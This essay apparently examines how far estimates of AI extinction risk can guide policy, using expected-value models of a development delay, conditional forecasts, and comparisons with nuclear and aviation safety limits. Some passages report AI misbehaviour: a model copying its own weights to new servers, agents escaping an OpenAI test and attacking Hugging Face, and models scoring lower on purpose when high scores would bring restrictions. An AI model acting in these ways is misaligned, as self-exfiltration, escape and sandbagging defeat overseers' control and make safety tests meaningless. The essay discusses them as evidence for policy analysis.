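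In a comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, Aryeh Englander objects that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Protecting hospitals better against cyberattacks would presumably be one such policy. Englander agrees, but adds that policies should also work well if the risk is high. A measure that is worthwhile at a risk of 0.01% could be far too weak at 50%.

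*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that people who dismiss AI risk are either confident that the risk is negligible or think we should ignore a risk that isn't, and that both positions seem unreasonable. Narayanan and Kapoor hold neither, since they want governments to address the risk. They object to coercion based on a number nobody can justify, and a person could share that objection while privately believing in a 50% risk.

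Rough survey figures are enough to disprove the claim that nobody in AI is worried and to justify paying for research, but not to choose between two expensive policies.

Khlaaf's objection is weaker against the separate steps of a forecast than against the final number. Extinction can't be observed in advance, but researchers can test whether AI systems have the abilities a takeover would require. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory study in which an AI model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) to new servers. It also reports that models could not yet reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. Someone whose p(doom) depends on AI spreading beyond its owners' control should change it as such results come in.

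The objection is much stronger against Soares's argument that a self-improving AI would use methods nobody has imagined. No test of a known method could reassure someone who believes this. He may be right, but the more his forecast relies on unknown methods, the less anyone can check it in advance.

The sceptics are right that no p(doom) comes from a tested method, that none deserves the trust people give a weather forecast, and that a survey median can't justify a burdensome restriction by itself. But an unreliable estimate doesn't make the risk low, and a government that ignores every estimate still bases its policy on an assumption about how large the risk is.

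### What a decision about delay needs

Suppose a government is considering whether to delay the development of advanced AI. Let p be the probability of a bad outcome without the delay, V the value of a good outcome, L the loss from a bad one, and c the harm from the delay, such as medical treatments arriving later. Without the delay, the expected value is (1 − p)V − pL.

If the delay lowers the risk by a fixed amount d, the expected value becomes (1 − p + d)V − (p − d)L − c. Subtracting the first expression from the second gives the net gain:

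d(V + L) − c

The starting risk p cancels out, so a delay that lowers the risk by two percentage points is worth the same whether the risk falls from 50% to 48% or from 5% to 3%.

A delay might instead remove a share r of whatever risk there is, perhaps by giving researchers time to find a tenth of the faults that would have led to disaster. The reduction is then rp, and the net gain is:

rp(V + L) − c

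Now the starting risk matters. The table uses V = L = 1 and c = 0.02, so the delay loses 2% of the value of a good outcome. The last column shows a delay that increases the risk, for example because careful companies stop and careless ones don't.

| Starting risk | Delay lowers risk by 2 points | Delay removes a tenth of the risk | Delay increases the risk by a twentieth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.02 | −0.01 | −0.025 |
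| 10% | +0.02 | 0 | −0.03 |
| 50% | +0.02 | +0.08 | −0.07 |

If the delay removes a tenth of the risk, it is worthwhile when the risk is above 10%. Someone who thinks the outcome is a coin toss should support it, and someone who puts the risk at 5% should oppose it. If the delay instead increases the risk, it does the most harm when the risk is already high, so the person at 50% has more reason to oppose it than the person at 5%. People who believe that AI is very dangerous can therefore disagree completely about a pause even if they have the same p(doom).

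How much an action reduces the risk can easily matter more than how large the risk is. Suppose Ana puts the risk at 50% but thinks a delay would remove only a hundredth of it, because one country would pause while others carried on. Her net gain is 0.5 × 0.01 × 2 − 0.02, or −0.01. Raj puts the risk at 15% but thinks the delay would remove a fifth of it, so his net gain is 0.15 × 0.2 × 2 − 0.02, or +0.04. Raj should support the delay and Ana should oppose it, although her p(doom) is more than three times his. Telling a minister that the outcome is a coin toss gives her p, but she also needs to know d or r.

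Gowers doesn't know how worried he should be, but he has joined the scientific advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman set up in September 2026. He argues that the work would be worth doing if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%. His argument rests on the change in risk, so it holds for any starting risk of at least 0.1%. But the 0.1% reduction is a supposition, and nobody has a record of past successes from which to estimate it, so the sceptics' doubts about estimates of the risk also apply to estimates of the reduction.

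In the model, a large enough loss can justify a delay even when the loss is unlikely. A delay that removes a share r of the risk is worthwhile if p is greater than c/(r(V + L)). With r = 10% and c = 0.02, the threshold is 10% if L is 1, about 1.8% if L is 10, and 0.2% if L is 100. If L is 100, even the superforecasters' 0.38% probability of extinction by 2100 would justify the delay.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal punishment outweighs any earthly sacrifice. Someone who counts all the people who might ever live can make L so large that preventing extinction always comes first. Their warning is sound, because when L is large, a small error in an unreliable p can lead to a drastic policy. But a large L also multiplies the harm from a policy that backfires, so it mostly makes the sign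 of d more important and doesn't automatically favour restrictions.

### Forecasts that already assume a response

A low p(doom) can mislead a government if the forecaster expects that government to act. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives an example. Suppose astronomers find a large asteroid heading for Earth and are certain that people will deflect it. They could truthfully put the probability of an impact at about 0%. Canceling the deflection mission because of that figure would be absurd, since the figure depends on the mission going ahead.

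The same mistake is harder to notice with AI. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 40% if governments do nothing and 5% if they respond strongly, and thinks there is a 90% chance they will. Her overall figure is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40%, or 8.5%. A minister who reads only that figure may decide no response is needed, which would raise the risk to 40%.

In some cases no single figure can be right. Suppose everyone knows that governments will respond if, and only if, the published risk is at least 10%. The risk is 40% if they do nothing and 5% if they respond. Publishing any figure below 10% then leads to a risk of 40%, and publishing 10% or more leads to a risk of 5%, so no figure matches the risk that results. The forecaster can avoid the problem by publishing both conditional figures, which stay true whatever the governments do. The gap of 35 percentage points between them is also her estimate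 of how much a response would lower the risk, which the delay model calls d.

Adding "if nothing is done" to a forecast therefore removes the circularity, as long as people agree on what "nothing" means. The reader who wrote about the asteroid doubted that they could. With climate change, we can at least describe a world in which nobody tries to cut emissions. But AI companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development, because customers want products that follow instructions. A world without any such effort is hard to imagine, and the reader concluded that probabilities of AI catastrophe are useless.

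Odds can help a minister compare the policies she could actually choose, such as keeping present laws or requiring companies to pass an independent test before they train a larger model. She doesn't need an estimate for a world without any safety work. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts for one estimate if companies and governments carried on as they were and another if they took practical precautions. Forecasters can compare any two policies this way, as long as both are described clearly enough that everyone imagines the same thing.

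### Tolerable risk in nuclear power and aviation

Governments already decide how much danger an industry may impose on the public. The UK's Health and Safety Executive treats a 1-in-10,000 chance of death per year as the highest tolerable risk to a member of the public from an industrial hazard, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

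American nuclear regulation is stricter about sudden deaths from reactor accidents. Since 1986, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has aimed to keep the risk of such a death for people living near a plant below 0.1% of their risk of dying in all other accidents, or about one in two million a year. For large airliners, US and European regulators expect manufacturers to show that a failure that would destroy the aircraft is likely to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

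Extinction would kill everyone, so a probability of extinction is also each person's risk of dying that way. The table spreads each of three estimates evenly over the years it covers and compares the yearly risk with the British limit of 1 in 10,000.

| Probability of extinction by AI | Average risk per year | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A coin toss by 2100, starting in 2026 | 1 in 107 | 93 times as high |
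| 3% by 2100 (AI experts, 2022) | 1 in 2,600 | 4 times as high |
| 0.38% by 2100 (superforecasters, 2022) | 1 in 20,500 | Half as high |

Even the superforecasters' figure is about 49 times the level that the British regulator considers broadly acceptable. An industrial plant with that risk could operate, but its owner would have to keep looking for affordable ways to make it safer. By this standard, the dispute between experts and superforecasters affects whether AI companies should be allowed to continue, but the companies would have to take precautions under either estimate.

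The comparison fails because the numbers are produced differently. Aircraft manufacturers test parts and calculate how likely several are to fail together. Nuclear engineers do the same, and they can also check their results against experience. One common American target is fewer than one accident with severe core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. The world's reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, so at that rate we would expect about two such accidents. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima alone, which suggests that the industry as a whole has not met the target. Bengio and colleagues note that AI developers can't yet give comparable, quantified assurances that their systems will avoid a particular kind of harm.

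Limits on individual risk are also of little use for judging the risk that everyone dies at once. If a hazard gives each of ten million people a separate 1-in-10,000 chance of death per year, about a thousand die each year and society continues. Regulators often worry more about accidents that kill many people at once. The British regulator considers the risk of an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if such an accident is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. No such standard covers the death of everyone, which would also leave no one to learn from the accident.

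Another difference is who has to prove what. The manufacturer of a new aircraft has to show that it is safe before an airline can fly it, so a missing risk estimate keeps it on the ground. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on people who want to restrict AI, and for that reason they deliberately leave aside arguments that the risk estimates might be too low. If governments applied the aviation rule to AI, the lack of a reliable way to estimate the risk would be a reason to withhold permission. No p(doom) can settle which rule is right, because the choice depends on how one weighs the freedom to build AI against the safety of people who never agreed to the risk. Véliz compares the executives who make these decisions with bankers before the 2008 financial crisis, who gambled mostly with other people's lives.

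Governments also can't simply copy the level of danger the public tolerates. People tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones, says James Hammitt, director of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, in *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process that?* (Broad and Metz, 2026). They see flying as more dangerous than driving, although it isn't. AI is new, poorly understood and outside most people's control, so Hammitt would expect it to cause great concern whatever the actual risk.

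### How the International AI Safety Report treats likelihood

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the closest thing governments have to an agreed scientific assessment of AI risk. Bengio chaired it, Hinton and Narayanan were senior advisers, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it. Its section on loss of control gives no probability of losing control of AI.

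Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. They report that experts disagree about whether outcomes as severe as human extinction are plausible, and they call the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous". They give no figure for the risk, but say that AI systems would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and access to the computers, money or infrastructure needed to do so.

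This resembles Carlsmith's list of premises without the percentages. A reader can see which condition has changed since the last edition, but can't tell how worried to be overall. The authors do use forecasts elsewhere, including some they developed with the Forecasting Research Institute on what AI will be able to do. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, which people can check within a few years, but not forecasts of extinction.

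Bengio and colleagues assessed the three conditions and concluded that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control but were improving. Their evidence ended in December 2025, seven months before AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test and attacked Hugging Face, so that judgement needs updating. A percentage from the same month would have gone out of date just as quickly, and it would have been harder to tell which part of the reasoning behind it needed to change.

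The International AI Safety Report says governments face an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lead to useless or harmful rules, while waiting for proof may leave people unprotected. One partial way out is an "if-then" commitment, in which a company decides in advance what it will do if a test finds a dangerous ability. For example, it might promise to restrict access to any model that can help a novice make a biological weapon. People can make and enforce such a promise without agreeing on p(doom).

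Somebody still has to choose the threshold, and Bengio and colleagues found no established way to check a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before it releases a model. The tests can also miss the abilities they are meant to detect. Some models can now tell when researchers are testing them, and in experiments, some scored lower than usual when told that a high score would lead to restrictions.
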